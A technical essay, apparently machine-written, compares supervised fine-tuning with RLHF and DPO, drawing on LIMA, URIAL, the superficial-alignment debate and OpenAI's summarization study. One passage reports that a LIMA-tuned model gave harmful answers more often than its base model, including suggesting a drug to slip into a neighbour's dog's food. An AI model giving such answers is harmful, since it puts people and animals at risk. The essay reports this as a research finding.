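# Instruction tuning on demonstrations versus RLHF: what supervised fine-tuning can and cannot teach

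## How models learn from demonstrations and from comparisons

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of general text, which produces a base model that can write fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Turning it into an assistant takes further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts. People also call this instruction tuning when the prompts are instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that such judges would prefer.

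Leading assistants are usually trained on both demonstrations and comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and many developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. People have argued about whether the comparisons are necessary ever since ChatGPT came out. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) recalls that many companies doubted in 2023 that they needed RLHF at all, and that open research groups could not afford preference data at $100,000 to $1 million. Demonstrations are cheaper and simpler, but how much they can do alone depends a good deal on what each method optimises.

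### Demonstrations

A base model continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with more questions about capitals, because many pages contain lists of questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had learned the fact, but the comparison does not isolate what SFT contributes, because Tülu 3 had also been through preference training and some reinforcement learning. Lambert does, however, credit SFT with the reliable question-and-answer format and RLHF with the warmth and polish.

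A demonstration is a prompt $x$ with one answer $y$, which a person or another model has written. The answer is a string of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and the SFT loss for that demonstration is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the next token of the demonstrated answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the tokens of a three-token answer, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30 = 3.10, and about three quarters of it comes from the least probable token. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss.

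This is the pretraining loss applied to different data. The main change is that developers mask the prompt. The prompt tokens remain in the model's input, but the loss is summed only over the answer tokens, so training does not push the model to predict what users type. Developers also use a lower learning rate, which Lambert puts at one to two orders of magnitude below the pretraining rate.

Suppose now that training could push the loss as low as it will go. Write $\pi_E(y \mid x)$ for the distribution of answers that the demonstrators, taken together, would write to prompt $x$. The average loss splits into two parts:

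$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(\pi_E) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(\pi_E)$ measures how much the demonstrators' answers vary, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the demonstrators', and it is zero only when the two are identical. The optimum of SFT is therefore the distribution of the demonstrators' answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) both present the method this way.

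If 70% of demonstrators answer a medical question without a caveat and 30% add one, an SFT model that fits the demonstrations perfectly will add a caveat 30% of the time. The loss does not depend on which group was right. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) makes the same point about general training text, using the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it half the time.

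The trouble may lie with the loss rather than the demonstrations. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) argues that matching a whole distribution is harder than giving one good answer, and may be impossible with the model and data at hand. It explores other ways to learn from the same examples. Real SFT runs also stop far short of the ideal, making only a few passes over a finite set of examples, and how the model responds to a new prompt depends heavily on what it learned in pretraining.

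### Comparisons

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes SFT as copying behaviour and RLHF as an attempt to uncover the objective behind it. With SFT, a developer can train a model to write good summaries by collecting good summaries, without defining what makes a summary good. RLHF is an attempt to learn that criterion, and it assumes that a numerical score can express what users want and that a neural network can learn the score.

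The raw material is a set of comparisons. People see a prompt with two answers, typically both from the SFT model, and pick the better one. Rafailov and colleagues note that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score $r$, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference:

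$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds.

The network that produces the scores is the reward model. Developers usually start from the SFT model, add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer, and train on the loss

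$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the judge preferred and $y_l$ the one the judge rejected. If the reward model puts the preferred answer ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it puts that answer behind by 1, the loss is 1.31.

The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a high score means that an answer is better than other answers to the same prompt, not that it is good. The formula also places all answers to a prompt on one scale and treats disagreement between judges as noise. If half the judges love jokes and half hate them, a joke gets a middling score that reflects neither group's view. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

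Next comes the reinforcement learning. The model draws answers to prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left to itself this goes wrong. The reward model has only seen answers of the sort the SFT model writes, and further afield its scores become unreliable, so training can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

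$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute the definition of the divergence into the objective and collect terms. For each prompt the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its best, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

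The ideal RLHF model's probability of giving an answer is the SFT model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the SFT model gives a certain answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model scores it 1 higher than every other answer. With $\beta = 1$, its probability rises to only about 0.3%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the answer comes up 96% of the time. An answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. The ideal RLHF model therefore redistributes probability among answers the SFT model could already give, but it can make a rare answer the usual one.

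Developers cannot compute this solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. They approximate it by sampling answers and adjusting the model, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The result depends on the reward model and on when they stop training.

The demonstrations still enter the formula through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from SFT. In SFT the average runs over the demonstrators' answers, so the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for any answer they write approaches zero. This pushes the model to cover everything the demonstrators do. In RLHF the average runs over the model's own answers, which lets the model specialise. It can drop half of the reference model's probability mass for a penalty of only $\beta \log 2$.

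### DPO, rejection sampling and on-policy data

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Solve the formula above for the reward, and it comes out as $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, the optimal model's probability for the answer over the reference model's, plus a term $\beta \log Z(x)$ that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $m(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the same ratio in the model under training. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

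$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log m(y_w) - \beta \log m(y_l)\big)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) widens the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected answer. It makes the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order, and it needs no sampling during training. Lambert points out that in practice even the preferred answer often becomes less probable, though the rejected one falls further. DPO and RLHF are both forms of preference training, which covers methods that learn from better and worse answers.

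Rejection sampling is cruder. The model generates several answers to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in the successful cases Lambert describes), a reward model scores them, and developers run ordinary SFT on the best. Best-of-N sampling selects answers the same way, but gives the best one to the user without updating the model.

Rejection sampling uses the same loss as SFT, but the model still learns from comparisons, because a reward model trained on comparisons selects the outputs used for training. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can have a similar effect. If the teacher was trained with RLHF, its answers already reflect human comparisons, and the student can learn some of those judgments even when its developers accurately report using only SFT.

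Methods also differ in where the training answers come from. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, and training data are on-policy when the model being trained generated them. Answers from people or from another model are off-policy. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two updates, which have similar forms. SFT moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, averaged over demonstrated answers. Reinforcement learning moves them along $r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, averaged over the model's own answers. The updates therefore differ in the source of $y$ and in the weight $r$, which can favour some answers over others.

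The source of $y$ could matter because during SFT the model learns to predict each token from the demonstrator's flawless text, but in use it has to continue its own output. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covered. Jiang and colleagues describe this problem as inherited from behaviour cloning, the older practice of training robots and game players by imitation, where small errors compound.

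Some methods fall between on-policy and off-policy training. Rejection sampling starts on-policy, but the batch goes stale as the model changes. DPO runs on a fixed set of pairs, which may come from the model's own SFT stage or from elsewhere. For two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) instead attempts on-policy training with demonstrations as the only human data. Comparisons and on-policy data can therefore be used separately. Standard RLHF uses both, so we can't tell from its success over SFT alone which of them is responsible.

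### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People who doubt SFT often say that it has a ceiling, and they mean at least three things by the word.

The demonstrators' skill is one limit on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning after pretraining, holds that a model trained to imitate a demonstrator can at best become as good as that demonstrator. Minimizing the SFT loss seems to set an even lower limit, because a model that copies the whole group gives typical answers rather than the group's best. But these limits don't always hold. If the demonstrators make different mistakes but agree on correct answers, the model's most probable answer can be better than what a typical demonstrator writes.

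Another is a plateau in performance as data grow. Lambert's rule of thumb is that about a million prompts provide a base for excellent further training, and that returns diminish quickly beyond that. Performance may level off well below the demonstrators' skill, for instance because the new prompts resemble the old ones.

The last limit is information missing from the data. *What Broke & Why* says that imitation can teach anything people can demonstrate, but not what they can only judge. A demonstration records the writer's final answer, but not the drafts they rejected or how much worse those drafts were. Better writers would raise the limit of skill, and new kinds of prompts might shift a plateau, but neither would supply this missing information. However, a large set of demonstrations does show which answers writers often give and which they avoid, which is some evidence about their preferences.

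There are three main views in the dispute over SFT and RLHF. The first is that good demonstrations are enough, because the base model already has the knowledge and a modest number of well-chosen answers shows it how to respond. This view is associated with LIMA, a 2023 paper that fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples. The second is that comparisons teach the model things demonstrations can't, namely which of two plausible answers is better and what to avoid. The third is that feedback on the model's own outputs is what matters, because only that corrects the mistakes the model actually makes.

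## The view that good demonstrations are enough

The case for using demonstrations alone starts with pretraining. To predict the next token of a chemistry textbook or a programming forum, a base model has to learn a lot of chemistry and programming. Fine-tuning adds very little text by comparison, so most of an assistant's knowledge probably comes from pretraining. But the base model lacks a consistent way of answering. Its training text contained careful answers, sarcastic ones and long lists of unanswered questions, and it can continue a prompt in any of these ways. If fine-tuning only has to select one style that the model can already produce, a few excellent examples may be enough to specify it. In that case, developers should focus on improving their examples and can do without comparisons.

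There is a formal argument too, which Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, helps to make. Perfect SFT reproduces the demonstrators' distribution $\pi_E$ without any reward, so if that distribution is the one a developer wants, a reward has nothing to improve. The RLHF solution from the previous section leads to the same place. Choose the reward

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

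and substitute it into $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \, e^{r/\beta}$. The reference model cancels, and $\pi^* = \pi_E$ (provided the reference model gives some probability to every answer the demonstrators write). A developer who wanted exactly $\pi_E$ and had a perfect reward model would get from RLHF what perfect SFT gives directly.

A model should not copy its demonstrators' disagreements when one side is right. For this reason, Sun concludes that SFT suits tasks with a narrow range of good answers better than open-ended ones. One remedy is to choose demonstrations that already agree in the ways that matter.

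### LIMA

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (here, the training that makes a base model an assistant) "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for alignment. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples.

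Of LIMA's 1,000 training examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The team wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts with answers in a single style. From Stack Exchange they took high-scoring questions and the top answer to each, if it had a score of at least 10. They then dropped answers that were very short or very long, were written in the first person or mentioned other answers. The answers they wrote themselves often acknowledge the question before addressing it. Stack Exchange votes are human judgments of quality, so selecting answers by score brought some human preferences into LIMA's data.

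Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. All the answers dated from April 2023.

| Compared with | LIMA preferred | Tie | Other model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

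The abstract reports that LIMA's answers were as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, a figure that combines ties and wins. The result against DaVinci003 was more surprising because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF. But OpenAI had also started from a different base model and used different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Only Alpaca 65B shared LIMA's base model, and it too was trained only on demonstrations, 52,000 of them, so the study has no comparison of SFT and RLHF from the same base model. According to a footnote, the people who wrote most of the test prompts had also been in close contact with the people who wrote training prompts.

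A smaller test is better evidence for the hypothesis. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten trial conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 example dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Ten conversations is a small sample, but the change is large. Thirty dialogues can hardly have taught the model how conversation works, so it had probably learned most of that in pretraining.

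An appendix to the LIMA paper reports that as training went on, LIMA got worse at predicting a held-out set of Stack Exchange answers, while ChatGPT graded LIMA's own answers higher and higher. Zhou and colleagues had to choose the final version by hand, because held-out prediction, the usual measure of progress, was misleading. So the model wasn't improving by matching the distribution of good answers more closely, and the formal argument explains little about why LIMA worked. The result fits well enough with the idea that training was settling the model into a manner of answering.

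Filtering Stack Exchange training answers for quality and style raised a smaller LLaMA model's scores by half a point on a six-point scale, with ChatGPT as the grader. But in *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues simply trained models on the 1,000 longest answers from standard datasets. With GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 as judges, these models consistently beat models trained on carefully selected examples, including LIMA's. Either hand-picking matters less than Zhou and colleagues thought, or these judges favor long answers.

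### What tuning changes, token by token

LIMA's evidence was indirect. A small amount of training worked well, so the training probably taught the model little. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined directly how tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They had a tuned model, such as Llama-2-7b-chat, answer a question by always taking its most probable token. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where the tuned model's next token ranked in the base model's predictions.

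Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Lin and colleagues called tokens outside the top three "shifted". These made up 5% to 8% of the total, depending on the pair of models, and most were words like "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "Remember", which set a tone, introduce a list or begin a refusal. Words that conveyed facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer, for example, the base model would also have written the key word, "Chihuahua". The two models differed most in the first few tokens of an answer.

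These percentages understate the effect of tuning. The base model predicts each token from the tuned model's text so far, so whenever the two disagree, it continues from the tuned model's choice instead of its own. In a 200-token answer, 6% is 12 places where the base model would probably have written something else, and after the first of them it might have given a different answer altogether, since a single word such as "cannot" can reverse what an answer says.

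The result also doesn't favour SFT over RLHF. Meta had used both on Llama-2-chat, and the KL penalty in RLHF is meant to keep a model close to its starting point. Lin and colleagues found similarly few shifted tokens in Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had only been through SFT, so both kinds of training look superficial by this measure.

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt might do the same job. Lin and colleagues built a method on this idea and called it URIAL. It leaves the base model's weights alone and puts about 1,000 tokens in front of the user's question: a description of a helpful and honest assistant, then three questions with model answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The averages were:

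| Base model | Base model with a plain template | Base model with URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

Much of URIAL's score depended on the style of its examples. With ordinary, plainly written examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7b scored only 3.18. Lin and colleagues had modelled theirs on ChatGPT and GPT-4, with numbered lists and a friendly summary at the end, and they suspected that those models used lists because of human feedback. They took the description of the assistant from Llama-2-chat. URIAL shows that three examples can convey a style that GPT-4, and perhaps people, like, but not that anyone would have known to write in that style if RLHF had not produced it first.

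Later tests have only partly confirmed the scores. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. URIAL was competitive on the first turn, but it matched the official tuned version only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both of which had been in the original study. It did much worse on the second turn, perhaps because the prompt contains no example of a second turn. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports better results for prompting. Given examples and rough hints about content, base models produced answers as close to those of tuned models as the tuned models' answers were to each other, although the hints gave away part of the answer.

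### Abilities that do not look superficial

Lin and colleagues acknowledged that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning, and the strongest evidence against the hypothesis has come from mathematics. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it rated the LIMA copy's better 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%.

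This is a problem for the original LIMA study, which relied on the same kind of judgments, although most of its judges were people. The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* makes the related criticism that Zhou and colleagues reported no benchmark tests.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes. Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They call the superficial alignment hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". If they are right, fine-tuning teaches more than a format, and 1,000 general examples aren't enough. But all the improvement they measured came from SFT, so their results aren't an argument for training on comparisons. Someone could reject the hypothesis entirely and still think that demonstrations are enough, as long as there are plenty of the right ones.

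Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They froze all of a base model except its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and trained that layer to imitate a tuned model's predictions. Changing this layer can restyle the output but leaves the rest of the model's processing unchanged. In their tests on two Llama 2 models, the new layer eliminated harmful and toxic answers, just as full tuning had. On average, it recovered 78% of full tuning's gain in truthfulness and 58% of its gain in maths.

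Chen and colleagues give an example of what went missing. Asked for the price of an order of pastries, the restyled model set out the steps correctly but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The tuned model used much the same method and got the correct total, 694. Counting shifted tokens would not show how much the one wrong digit matters. Other definitions of "superficial" might well give other percentages, since shallow knowledge is not guaranteed to be in the last layer.

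Demonstrations can fail to teach even an easily learned manner of answering if they don't cover it. In these tests, refusing harmful requests came out as entirely superficial, yet Llama-2-7b trained on LIMA's examples gave harmful answers more often than the base model did, at a rate of 0.84 against 0.66. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples dealt with such requests. URIAL's prompt, which includes an example answer that Lin and colleagues wrote to a request for ways to torture a friend, brought the rate down to 0.07.

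Zhou and colleagues had seen signs of this. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when the intent was implicit. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it suggested a drug. They conceded that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer. They also said that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale, which is a serious problem for the view that developers should put their effort into better examples.

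### The hypothesis since 2025

Few people now defend the superficial alignment hypothesis as Zhou and colleagues worded it. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert still thinks of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways of drawing out what a base model can do. But he calls the hypothesis wrong and points to the gains that such training now brings on reasoning tests.

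The most careful restatement comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They think the two sides have talked past each other because Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Their replacement is a quantity they call task complexity:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

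This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use a model with weights $\theta$. The program might contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program when it can use a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the true minimum length, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it, and some were very short. On GSM8K, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of around 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For instruction following, the best scores required programs of a little over a megabyte. After the developers' own post-training, about a kilobyte was enough to get close to the best score. The developers had trained on data from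 the same two benchmarks, which may partly explain why so little was needed.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues can therefore accept what Raghavendra and colleagues found, because the target $\delta$ is part of the definition, and a fair score may take very little information even if an excellent one takes a great deal. But this makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because they decline to say how short a program has to be. A more serious problem for anyone choosing between SFT and RLHF is that the measure covers only the finished program and leaves out what it took to find it. A developer might need 100,000 comparisons to learn what to put in a good style guide for an assistant, even if the guide fits on one page.

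Other recent work keeps part of the hypothesis. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small amount of SFT on the bare structure of an answer was enough to teach a model that format, and that reinforcement learning on checkable problems then improved its reasoning. The model had only a billion parameters, and the rewards did not come from human preferences. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the hypothesis holds for how models represent a text, but not for the model as a whole. Post-training altered weights in the early layers and changed how the models used those representations to answer a question, which affected the quality of their judgments. The forum post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* discusses a closely related idea, the persona selection model, in which a base model learns to simulate many characters and later training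 selects one of them, the assistant.

### Demonstrations from a stronger model

None of this compares demonstrations with preference training while holding everything else fixed. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) came closer, using AI models in place of human judges.

Developers trained many open models of the time in two steps. They first ran SFT on answers from a teacher model, then preference training on comparisons made by a critic model, typically with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the critic. The second step raised scores a good deal, but it also brought in the judgment of a better model, so the gain may not have come from comparisons alone.

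Sharma and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the prompts the same and changing the teacher. They trained one group of models with SFT on a tenth of the prompts and then DPO on the rest, with GPT-4 as the critic. They trained the other group with SFT alone on all of the prompts. When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations for both groups, the DPO step could add more than 10 percentage points to a model's win rate against an older OpenAI model. When GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for the SFT group, SFT alone matched or beat the two-step method for every base model they tried. Using GPT-4 as both teacher and critic in the two-step method gave little or no improvement over SFT alone on GPT-4's answers. The results with Claude were much the same. If anything, the test favoured DPO, since the critic was also the final judge.

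They explain this with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile for quality, and the student's around the 40th. Training on comparisons between the student's own answers improves the student, but it can only promote answers the student already gives, and the student hardly ever gives a very good one. Copying the teacher works better, even though the teacher is imperfect. In theory, a smaller $\beta$ would make the student's rare good answers much more likely, but the learned reward is too inaccurate to rely on that heavily. The toy problem slightly understates how well the real two-step method can work, because in that method one answer of each pair came from the teacher.

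OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so the study shows that SFT can pass on the results of human comparisons, but not whether SFT alone would have produced them.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their finding to human feedback, where they regard the advantage of RLHF over SFT as well documented. They explain that human demonstrators write worse answers than the ones they prefer. Writing a detailed and insightful answer to every prompt is demanding, and people who have to do it at scale may lack the knowledge or the incentive to do it well, but they may still prefer the detailed answer when they see one. GPT-4 writes such answers easily, so there is less of a gap between what it writes and what it prefers. Comparing answers also saves people effort, whereas for a language model, reading two long answers can cost more than writing a new one.

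## The view that comparisons carry what demonstrations lack

Sharma and colleagues warned that people, unlike GPT-4, often write worse answers than the ones they prefer. The case for comparisons starts from that gap. Someone who could never write a good sonnet may still be able to pick the better of two, and a developer can learn something from that choice that they couldn't learn from the person's own sonnet. If judging is easier than writing, comparisons pass on the annotators' skill as readers, which is usually greater than the writing skill that demonstrations pass on.

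In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that the SFT loss does not distinguish a serious error, such as a made-up fact, from a trivial one, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. Suppose a demonstrated summary reads "She quit her job in March". The model gives "quit" a probability of 0.3 and "left" 0.7, and later gives "March" 0.3 and "May" 0.7. Writing "left" would barely change the meaning, while writing "May" would make the summary false. But "quit" and "March" each add $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$ to the loss, so training penalizes both errors equally.

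A model that matched its demonstrators perfectly would learn when to write "March", so the argument applies only to models that match them imperfectly, which in practice is all of them. Models have limited capacity and limited data, and SFT directs both towards whatever is hard to predict, much of which is wording.

The other argument is that SFT raises the probability of every demonstration, good or bad. Developers can partly correct for this by removing bad demonstrations and by having the finished model always choose its most probable token, which suppresses rare and odd answers. Neither method helps much when the typical demonstration is poor.

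CNN/Daily Mail, a standard dataset of news summaries, shows how this can happen. Its summaries are the bullet-point highlights from the news sites. On a seven-point scale, Stiennon's labellers gave these highlights an average of 5.54 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Length explained some of the difference, but the opening sentences were still slightly ahead after adjusting for it, at 5.68. The researchers then read 20 cases where labellers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, probably because their writers often assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, they added something that was not in the article. A model that imitated the highlights perfectly would have both faults, and would do no better than a program that copies the first three sentences.

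### Summaries of Reddit posts

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, collected 123,169 posts with such summaries, roughly two thirds of them about relationships. They kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on the results, and used SFT to train models built like GPT-3 on them.

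For the second stage, the researchers hired labellers to compare pairs of summaries. Before seeing the post, the labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. They then chose the better summary. The researchers trained a reward model on 64,832 of these comparisons and used it to train the SFT model further with PPO, with the usual KL penalty.

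Labellers compared each model's summary with the one the Reddit user had written. A model that did as well as these users, who were its demonstrators, would win 50% of the time. A supervised model with about 13 billion parameters won 43% of the time, and a feedback model a tenth of its size won 61%.

One post came from a 20-year-old man about to go on his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach. In his own summary, he called it his first date after three years in a relationship, which could mislead anyone who hadn't read the post. The supervised model's summary mentioned a date at the beach with a girl he had just met, but left out that it was his first. The feedback model's summary included that detail, the bike ride and his nerves.

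It was also longer, and the feedback models did write longer summaries in general. The researchers corrected for this with a logistic regression on the labellers' choices. It predicts the choice from which models wrote the two summaries and from the ratio of their lengths $\ell$, roughly like this:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + \gamma \log(\ell_A / \ell_B)\big)$$

Here $q$ estimates each model's quality and $\gamma$ estimates how much labellers favour length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and gives a preference rate that controls for length. This lowered the feedback models' win rates by about five percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter version still beat the Reddit users about 65% of the time. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models.

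A correction for length doesn't clearly count against the feedback model, because a summary of 45 tokens can cover more of a post than one of 25, and the researchers wanted summaries with good coverage. But the reward model did give length too much weight. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

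Labellers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality. They gave the top mark to 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% of those written by Reddit users. The feedback model also scored higher on accuracy and coherence, but its biggest gain was in coverage.

These numbers are strong evidence that the feedback models wrote better summaries by the labellers' standards, but weaker evidence that comparisons carry something demonstrations can't, because the two kinds of data came from different people. Reddit users wrote the demonstrations, quick summaries of a line or two for strangers. The comparisons came from paid labellers whom the researchers had trained, corrected and sometimes dismissed, aiming for judgments that matched their own. If those labellers had written the demonstrations, a supervised model might have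 done much better, but the team could not afford to collect enough such demonstrations to test this.

#### What the reward model learned

Tests of the reward model offer direct evidence on the argument about serious and trivial errors. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. The larger of their reward models did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it said she had left him instead of he had left her, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It had therefore learned that a small change in wording can greatly change the meaning. By contrast, a supervised model's log-probability did not predict which of two feedback-model summaries people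 would prefer.

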